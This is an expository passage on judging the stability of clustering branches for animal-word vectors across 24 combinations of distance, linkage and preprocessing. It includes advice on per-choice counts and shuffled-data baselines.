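The perfect count for dog and cat is the least informative result in the table, because two items that are each other's nearest neighbour join directly under all four linkages, and random data also contain such pairs. The mammals' lower count is much better evidence, because a group of 12 rarely reaches that count by chance.

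For the animals, the total does not show which choices the branch depends on. If the 12 trees that contain the branch are exactly those made without whitening, the branch depends entirely on whitening and not on distance or linkage. If they are scattered across all the choices, the branch is unstable. The researcher should therefore report the counts separately for each distance, linkage and kind of preprocessing.

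The list of choices also affects the totals. If the researcher had compared centred with uncentred vectors instead of using whitening, 4 of the 24 trees would have been duplicates, because centring does not change Euclidean distances. Adding more linkages that favour compact groups would raise the count for compact groups. Fixing the list before looking at any trees prevents the researcher from choosing analyses that support a preferred branch. Running the shuffled data through the same list shows how much agreement the analyses produce by themselves.
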